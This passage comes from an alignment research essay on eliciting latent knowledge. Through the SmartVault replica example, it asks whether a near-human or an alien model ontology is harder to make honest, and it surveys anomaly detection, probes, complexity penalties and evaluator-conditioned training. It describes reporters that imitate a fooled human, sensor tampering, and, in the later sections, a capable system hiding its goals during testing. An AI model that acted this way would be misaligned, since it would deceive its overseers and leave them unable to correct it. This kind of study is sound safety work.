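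People have to supply trusted cases and several measurements that are hard to tamper with all at once. A commenter on *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, an online post about the work, doubted that such measurements exist for most of the important tasks people want AI to do.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, returned to models that answer correctly for "Alice" and make systematic errors for "Bob". They used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising "Alice". The detectors learned what activations normally look like from easy questions with a few Alice-like names. They were then tested on picking out the Bob-like prompts among hard questions with new names. A typical detector measured how far the activations for a new prompt lay from the normal average,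 allowing for how much activations usually vary in each direction.

The table gives AUROCs for three of the ten tasks. The "best" columns show the most successful detector, which nobody could have identified in advance.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Populations of cities | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
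| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

No detector worked on every task for both models. The population task was unusually hard because the right answer was always "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones. Mistral's detectors still worked on this task, but Llama's did not.

Detectors did better when Johnston and colleagues also gave them unlabelled prompts from the test. For Mistral, the best average over all tasks rose from 0.852 to 0.936. That detector scored 0.926 even on questions where Bob's faulty method gives the right answer. ARC's proposal calls for flagging such cases, where a familiar answer is reached in an unfamiliar way, but many of the flagged answers would then be correct.

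### Reshaping the model's concepts

Developers could try to make a model's concepts more human from the start, instead of looking for disagreements. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind and its collaborators did this with image models. They used a game in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, for example, most people choose the starfish, but most of the models chose the cat because they gave more weight to features like background colour and texture.

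Psychologists had already collected millions of these judgments, but for only a few thousand images. A large model trained directly on so few images would fit them too closely and lose other skills. The researchers therefore went through three steps:

1. They froze a strong image model and trained a small adapter on top of it to match the human judgments.
2. They used this "teacher" to make millions of new odd-one-out choices among a million other images.
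3. They trained other models, the "students", on the teacher's choices.

The students' internal maps became more orderly, with animals, food and furniture in separate regions. The students also matched human judgments substantially more often, including a new set that the researchers had collected as a test. They became much better at learning a new category from a single picture and at making reliable decisions when the type of image changed, although both tasks were outside this training.

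The last result suggests that more human-like similarities help off-distribution. But people judged only a few thousand images, and the teacher extrapolated the rest. If the teacher matches people on those few thousand but differs from them on some of the million, the students will learn the teacher's errors. New human judgments can reveal these errors only on the images people judge.

Similarity judgments would not help with the replica either, because a photograph of a perfect replica looks just like a photograph of the original. Even an ideal map of how similar things look to people would put the two stones in the same place. Training on these judgments might make a model's concept of "diamond" more like ours, but it would not give the model the concept of "mine".

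Narrowing the gap would help more if a model had an alien ontology, but there would be less to build on. The adapter can only bring out similarities that are already easy to compute from the frozen model's features. Training can change the students more deeply, but it would still require a good teacher first.

### Asking for an ideal evaluator's answer

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* starts from the fact that human feedback contains errors, and that developers often know roughly what kind. Its procedure is as follows:

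1. Attach to each training example a plain description of the evaluator who will judge it, including the evaluator's weaknesses.
2. Train the model on that evaluator's feedback, flaws included.
3. In use, attach the description of an ideal evaluator, who never appeared in training.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes an experiment in which a user proposed an answer to a one-digit sum and the model had to reply that it was correct or incorrect. When the answer was wrong, saying so always earned 1 point, while agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how "suggestible" the evaluator was. A label gave the evaluator's suggestibility, which ranged from 33% to 100%. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%.

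The model then wrongly agreed on 21.6% of questions, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled labels. Only about half of the proposed answers were wrong, so the two comparison models agreed with nearly all the wrong ones. The 21.6% is an average over nine training runs, and the model learned to use the label well in only six of them.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on politically slanted writing, labelled with its slant, and then asked it for unbiased answers. The model scored 64.8% on even-handedness, compared with 49.8% when trained without the labels. Before any of this training, it had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

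The sums are an easier test than they may appear. When the label was below about 67%, agreeing with a wrong answer earned less than 1 point, so the honest reply scored higher. About half of the training labels were in that range, so the model had plenty of practice at rejecting wrong answers for less suggestible evaluators and only had to extend the pattern down to 0%. The equivalent in the vault would be training on evaluators who catch some of the secret swaps.

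The model may learn the human concept or only a better imitation of the judge. For an ideal judge, the two could be equivalent, since a reporter that correctly worked out what a fully informed owner would answer would be using *h*. The risk is that the model extrapolates to the wrong ideal. Suppose the evaluators in training had a blurred camera, a sharp camera and a microscope. A model could extend that series to an evaluator with a perfect microscope, who examines the replica, finds every atom in place and answers "yes". The reporter would still be using *m*, even though the judge had improved at every step.

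The researchers also worry that the model may use the label mainly to work out which real evaluator is judging it, and so might discount a description of an evaluator who has never existed. They argue that a model has some reason to take even hypothetical descriptions seriously, but say they are uncertain. Neither experiment settles this, because a model that imitates a judge who never gets sums wrong gives the same answers as one that does the arithmetic.

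People have to describe their own flaws accurately and provide feedback of varying quality, and the model has to understand the description. A language model with mostly human concepts can probably understand it, but "an evaluator who knows all the facts" might be as hard to translate into an alien ontology as "my diamond".

### A sample or an assumption

Labels that are identical under both concepts can't distinguish them, so each of these methods needs either a sample of the inputs on which the concepts disagree or an assumption about those inputs.

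Diversify and Disambiguate needs a sample of cases from the disagreement set, although they can be unlabelled until the last step. Fitting a probe on both allies and rivals, and training KataGo on ring attacks, also worked by adding such cases. ARC's proposal assumes that dangerous cases involve a different mechanism and that the difference can be detected. DeepMind's method assumes that a teacher fitted to a few thousand images will judge a million others as people would. Evaluation-Conditioned Training assumes that a trend across flawed evaluators points towards the right ideal evaluator. Testing any of these assumptions requires cases from the disagreement set with known answers.

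The planner could be a good source of such cases. A wrong "yes" is most likely to be among its highest-scoring plans, so the owner could run the search without carrying out any plans, then give the top ones to the heads and to an anomaly detector. If one of those plans leaves a replica on the pedestal, a single investigation could rule out *m*. For plans whose effects nobody can work out, the owner would still have to rely on an assumption.

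## Is the near-human case easier or harder than the alien one?

A near-human concept is probably easier to correct than an alien one because the correction is small, but the need for correction is harder to notice because everything seems to work without it. Which matters more depends on whether the model also holds the human concept and on how hard someone is searching for options that score well.

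### Why a small gap should be easier to close

A yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit of information. If specifying the translation from an alien ontology into human concepts takes a million bits, determining it takes at least a million labels, unless training happens to favour the right translation anyway. In the replica case, the owner may only have to choose between *m*, "a stone with this make-up is in the vault", and "*m*, unless someone has taken the original away". One correctly labelled case is enough to decide between them, but it has to be one where the original was swapped for a replica. Many of the million labels in the alien case could come from ordinary nights and obvious thefts.

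People's labels are also nearly right already, and training can tolerate some noise. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines systems that detect human-named concepts in a trained network's features and then base a decision on those concepts alone. The systems still predicted the concepts accurately when 25% of the concept labels had random errors, because such errors average out. But accuracy fell to 21% when the concepts looked very different in training than in the task. The owner's errors are systematic too, because every secret swap is labeled "yes". Collecting more labels of this kind therefore only strengthens the case for *m*.

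Another advantage of the near-human case is that people can usually understand the difference once someone points it out. An owner who learns that the reporter confuses replicas with the original can describe the faulty cases in a sentence and ask separately whether anyone removed the stone. The errors of an alien concept may follow no pattern that a person could state. But understanding a gap doesn't guarantee that people can close it in a network. Retraining never stopped KataGo from losing to new ring attacks that people can defend against.

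### Picking out the truth with a few bits

Collin Burns argued in 2022 that people may need to supply very little information to find the truth inside a model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that behaves like truth, without using any labels. Their method presents each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and a probe gives the two versions probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimises

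(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second term stops the probe from assigning 50% to everything.

Burns built a wider argument on this method:

1. A model that predicts text well will consistently represent only a few features that behave like truth, such as what is actually true and what a person would say.
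2. A search for logically consistent features can find all of them.
3. What the model itself believes will be among them, because knowing whether a writer is truthful helps to predict what the writer will say next.
4. People then need only a few more bits to pick it out. Burns guessed between one and three, and thought that even ten, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, would be manageable.

Burns hoped that the last step might not need labels either, because the two features should differ on questions too hard for any person. The "what a person would say" feature should be near 50%, while the model's own belief would be near 0% or 100%.

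The argument is encouraging for a model that represents both *m* and *h* ("my diamond is in the vault"), because one bit would be enough to choose between them, but consistency doesn't provide that bit. After a secret swap, a probe for *h* gives *p*⁺ = 0 and *p*⁻ = 1, while a probe for *m* gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0. Both probes have zero loss and assign full confidence to their answers. Burns's test may not expose the human simulator here either, because a person watching a faked video is confidently wrong. The owner still needs a correct label from the disagreement set. If the model doesn't represent *h*, choosing among its existing features won't find it.

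Gao reports another version of Burns's argument, which uses a hypothetical list of correct answers to questions that humans could not answer at the time, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. If 1,000 such answers would be enough to identify the direct translator, then the translator has a description of about 1,000 bits, plus instructions for using the list, even though nobody can write that description down.

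Gao finds this plausible but thinks it helps little in practice. The argument is about Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, however long that program takes to run. "The prime factors of this 600-digit number" is a short description of something that may be far too hard to compute. Similarly, a translator with a short description could be very complicated as a neural network, which is the form that training searches over.

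This reply seems stronger against an alien ontology than against a near-human one. If the predictor already represents the fact that a thief took the original, a network could combine that fact with *m* using little extra computation. But training doesn't reward the combination until the labelled cases include a swap.

### Simplicity and the third reporter

Training methods often favour simple solutions, so Christiano and colleagues asked whether developers could get the direct translator by adding a complexity penalty to the reporter's loss. When all the labels are right, the direct translator and the human simulator both answer every question correctly, so the penalty favours the simpler one. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason about the world, while the direct translator only needs to specify how each human concept appears in the predictor's variables. This difference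 in complexity might grow if developers trained a reporter for a single question, such as where the diamond is, because the translator would then need only a few concepts but the simulator would still need most of the human model.

The proposal fails when the predictor is very large. The human simulator's length depends on the human's model, which stays the same size, while the translator may get longer as the predictor moves further from human concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking a predictor that reasons about low-level physics how many people are in a room. Each extra layer of description, from solid objects to molecules to atoms to fields, could lengthen the translation until imitating a person is simpler. They admit that the physical world isn't complex enough to extend this example forever, but point out that the inner workings of existing networks already look complicated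 enough to make translation hard.

With a near-human concept, there is a third reporter to consider, which reads *m* from the predictor and gives it as the answer to every question about *h*. Nobody seems to have tested how a complexity penalty would treat this reporter, so the argument below is based only on the structure of the problem. The lengths in the table are invented and are in bits.

| Reporter | Predictor holds only *m* | Predictor holds *m* and *h* | Very large alien predictor |
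|---|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Reads *m* unchanged | 100 | 100 | not available |
| Correct reporter | 140 | 100 | 5,000,000 |

When the predictor holds only *m*, the correct reporter consists of *m* plus an exception for swaps, which takes 40 bits here. The penalty removes the human simulator, as intended, but selects the reporter that uses *m* alone. An owner who had read only about the human simulator might wrongly conclude that the method had worked.

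Christiano and colleagues set aside a different kind of bad reporter, one that answers correctly except when the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". They expect any realistic preference for simplicity to rule it out, because it is the correct reporter with a pointless exception added. In the replica case, the *correct* reporter is the one with the exception, so the same preference works against it.

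Labelled swaps can outweigh the penalty. Suppose the reporters answer with 99.9% confidence, so that each wrong answer adds about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000) to the loss, and training minimises the sum of this loss and the reporter's length. The reporter that uses *m* starts 40 bits ahead and loses about 10 on each swap that the owner labels "no". Four swaps bring the two reporters roughly level, and a fifth puts the correct one ahead. A swap that the owner mistakenly labels "yes" cancels out one correctly labelled swap. With the alien predictor, the correct translator starts 4,000,000 bits behind the human simulator, so it would need about 400,000 correctly labelled cases in which a human observer would have been fooled.

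Training doesn't always favor the third reporter. If the model's concept were "my diamond, with no dust on it", the human concept would be simpler, and a complexity penalty would help. The danger is greatest for human concepts that depend on something extra, such as ownership or history, which seldom makes a difference in training.

If the predictor holds *h* as well as *m*, the correct reporter needs no exception. It only has to read a different variable, which may take no more bits. In that case, the penalty is little help in predicting which reporter training will produce. The result may depend on which variable is more prominent in the activations, as it seemed to in the game with allies and rivals.

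The table probably also overstates the length of the human simulator. A model trained on human writing already contains much of what it needs to imitate people, and Gao suggests that a predictor might have a set of circuits specifically for this. A reporter could use those circuits to get what a person watching would say almost as easily as it could read *m* or *h*. So training on human text makes the model more likely to hold *h*, but it also removes much of the human simulator's disadvantage.

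Christiano and colleagues considered several other penalties, each aimed at a difference between a human simulator and a direct translator, and found a weakness in every one. The last column extends their analysis to the reporter that uses *m*.

| The penalty discourages | How a bad reporter might escape it | Effect on the reporter that uses *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Long computations | The training questions may be easy enough to answer quickly by imitating a person | Favours it, because it skips the check for exceptions |
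| Reading variables that the predictor computes late | Once a thief has rigged the camera, it may already be clear what a person will believe | Little, because *m* and *h* both come before the video |
| Working with many different predictors | A human simulator could check which predictor it has and answer nonsense for any other | Little, because *m* also depends on this predictor's variables |
| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | A human simulator could learn to look consistent | None, because it applies one concept everywhere |

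Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing computation time more promising than penalizing complexity. A direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, and some set of training questions might make that advantage large enough. But a reporter that uses *m* reuses the same work and then does less additional computation than the direct translator.

### Whether anyone would notice

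An alien concept should cause errors in ordinary testing. If a reporter cannot find the diamond in the predictor's variables, it will get ordinary thefts wrong, and the owner won't use it. A reporter with a near-human concept gets those thefts right, so ordinary tests don't reveal where its concept differs from ours. KataGo's misjudgement of rings likewise stayed hidden through years of ordinary play.

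However, training keeps adjusting the reporter until it fits the labels, whatever the predictor's ontology, so the owner never sees a random reporter. With an alien predictor, the result might be a human simulator or a rough correlate of the diamond that happens to work on the training cases. Wentworth expects interpretability in an alien world to yield at best weak correlations that don't generalise well. A reporter that relied on a strong enough correlate would fit the definition of a near-human concept, even if nothing else in the model resembled human thought. Wentworth also suggests that a capable alien system would know that its goals must eventually diverge from ours, and so would have a reason to hide them during testing.

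The alien case should produce warnings more often than the near-human one, but not always. The most likely warnings appear during training, when the reporter may learn slowly, need many labels or do badly on slightly harder questions. A reporter that can read a near-human concept will probably have none of these problems.

After 10,000 correct answers, most owners would stop sending a guard to check the vault and would give the reporter more influence over which plans the system carries out. That increases the harm from a wrong "yes". Sending the guard might not help anyway, since the guard would find a stone that looks right. *structural proxies*, an essay on using today's AI failures to study future ones, suggests that a model's weakness under deliberate attack may be better evidence of what it has learned than its good scores on standard tests. If so, a clean test record is a poor reason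 to stop checking the model.

The near-human case may also be harder because the reporter can be sincere, which makes a lie detector useless. This argument is strongest when the model lacks *h*. If the model holds *h*, its activations may contain something that contradicts its answer. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned the language model Qwen 3.6-27B to assert false facts, then used a truth probe to measure how strongly each resulting model represented the true and false versions of its fact. All the models asserted the false version, but some still represented the true one much more strongly than others did, and those models tended to be more misaligned.

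If that held for the vault, a probe might reveal that a model represents "the owner's diamond is gone" while it outputs "yes". But an owner who labels secret swaps "yes" would be training such a model to assert what it represents as false, which could damage its behaviour more widely. A model without *h* would have no such conflict for a probe to detect or for training to worsen. The experiment shows only a correlation across implanted facts, so it is weak evidence about mistaken labels here.

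A wrong concept like *m* is already consistent, so training the model to answer consistently, for example when someone rewords a question, would not expose it. *structural proxies* argues that consistency makes a model settle on one picture of the world, which need not be the right one. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tests the idea on models with known faults. To create one fault, the researchers trained a model only on conversations in which the user was right and the model agreed, then checked whether it also agreed with users who were wrong. "Agree when the user is right" and "agree with the user" fit that training equally well. As the title indicates, making a model more consistent can entrench a fault like this.

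### The two cases side by side

Whether the near-human case is easier or harder than the alien one depends on which of three situations holds: the model has the human concept alongside its other concepts, the model lacks the human concept, or the human concept itself gives no settled verdict. All three can also arise with an alien ontology. For example, a model might plan using alien variables but keep a human concept of "my diamond" to predict what owners say.

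| Situation | Ontology | Average accuracy | Warning signs | Human labels | Proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Holds *h* | Near-human | High | A probe for *h* may contradict the answer | Very few, but from the disagreement set | None from feedback alone |
| (a) Holds *h* | Alien | High if the planner's facts reach *h* | Poor answers where they don't | Few if the link exists, many if not | None from feedback alone |
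| (b) Lacks *h* | Near-human | High | Probably none before a case in the disagreement set | A few for each kind of exception | None from feedback alone |
| (b) Lacks *h* | Alien | Low, or high by imitating people | Slow learning and low scores, unless it imitates people | A great many | None from feedback alone |
| (c) No settled verdict | Near-human | No correct "yes" or "no" to score | Few, since a firm answer hides the doubt | Some unclear cases, labelled as unclear | No single answer to prove right |
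| (c) No settled verdict | Alien | No correct "yes" or "no" to score | Answers may look arbitrary | More, since even describing the events takes a long translation | No single answer to prove right |

The last column is nearly the same for the near-human and alien ontologies. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty even when the model and its developers share the same variables. A closer match between concepts is therefore not enough for a proof of honesty.

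In situation (a), the near-human case is clearly easier. The model already has the right concept, the facts it needs are close by, and a few good labels could connect its answer to that concept. In the alien case, the model might also have the concept without applying it to what it knows. For example, a planner might track the stolen stone in its own terms without that information reaching the part of the model that represents "my diamond".

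The near-human case could turn out worse in situation (b). If the alien reporter fails its tests, the owner keeps the vault under human control and loses only the benefit of the system. If the near-human reporter passes, the owner lets a planner search for plans that satisfy *m*. I would still prefer the near-human reporter for a system that only advises people on ordinary cases, because it will nearly always be right. But for a system that searches hard and acts on the result, the alien reporter's obvious failure is safer than the near-human reporter's hidden one.

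In situation (c), the useful answer is easier to get from a near-human model, because the model can probably describe the events in terms people understand. But people will also be more tempted by the bad answer, since they readily accept a confident "yes" from a system that has always been right.

### Would a method built for alien ontologies be enough?

A method that worked in the worst case would cover near-human concepts too, because it would have to produce an honest reporter whatever the predictor's concepts were. But such a method may not exist. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that one was possible.

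Christiano and colleagues thought that several of their penalties could deal with the simplest version of the human simulator. But none of those penalties clearly favours *h* over *m*, so a developer who removed every human simulator could still end up with a reporter that uses *m*. By contrast, the methods that train several candidate concepts suit near-human concepts better than alien ones.

ARC's anomaly detection looks more promising for both cases because it should flag even a perfect replica. However, false alarms could make it too strict to use. ARC describes three reasons why the diamond might appear safe: either nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or a thief tampers with the sensors. If training includes no attempted thefts, the clever defence is as unusual as the tampering, and the method may flag both, leaving the owner with a SmartVault that could never use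 a new defence.

ARC has a tentative remedy that uses two sensors, the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both readings look normal because the diamond is safe. When a thief tampers with the sensors, the readings don't have that common cause. The system could therefore accept an unusual event as long as it affects both sensors through their usual common cause.

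This remedy seems to let the replica go undetected again. The replica rests on the plate and appears in the picture, so the two readings again share a cause, which is that a stone with the right make-up is on the pedestal (*m*). The strict version of the method detects the swap, but the version that permits new defences may accept it.

ARC points out that the real world provides many more relationships than two sensors do to help establish a fact. A plate that recorded weight continuously, for instance, might show the moment when no stone was on it. But the owner would have to think of adding one, because the camera and plate readings in ordinary training fit *m* as well as *h*.
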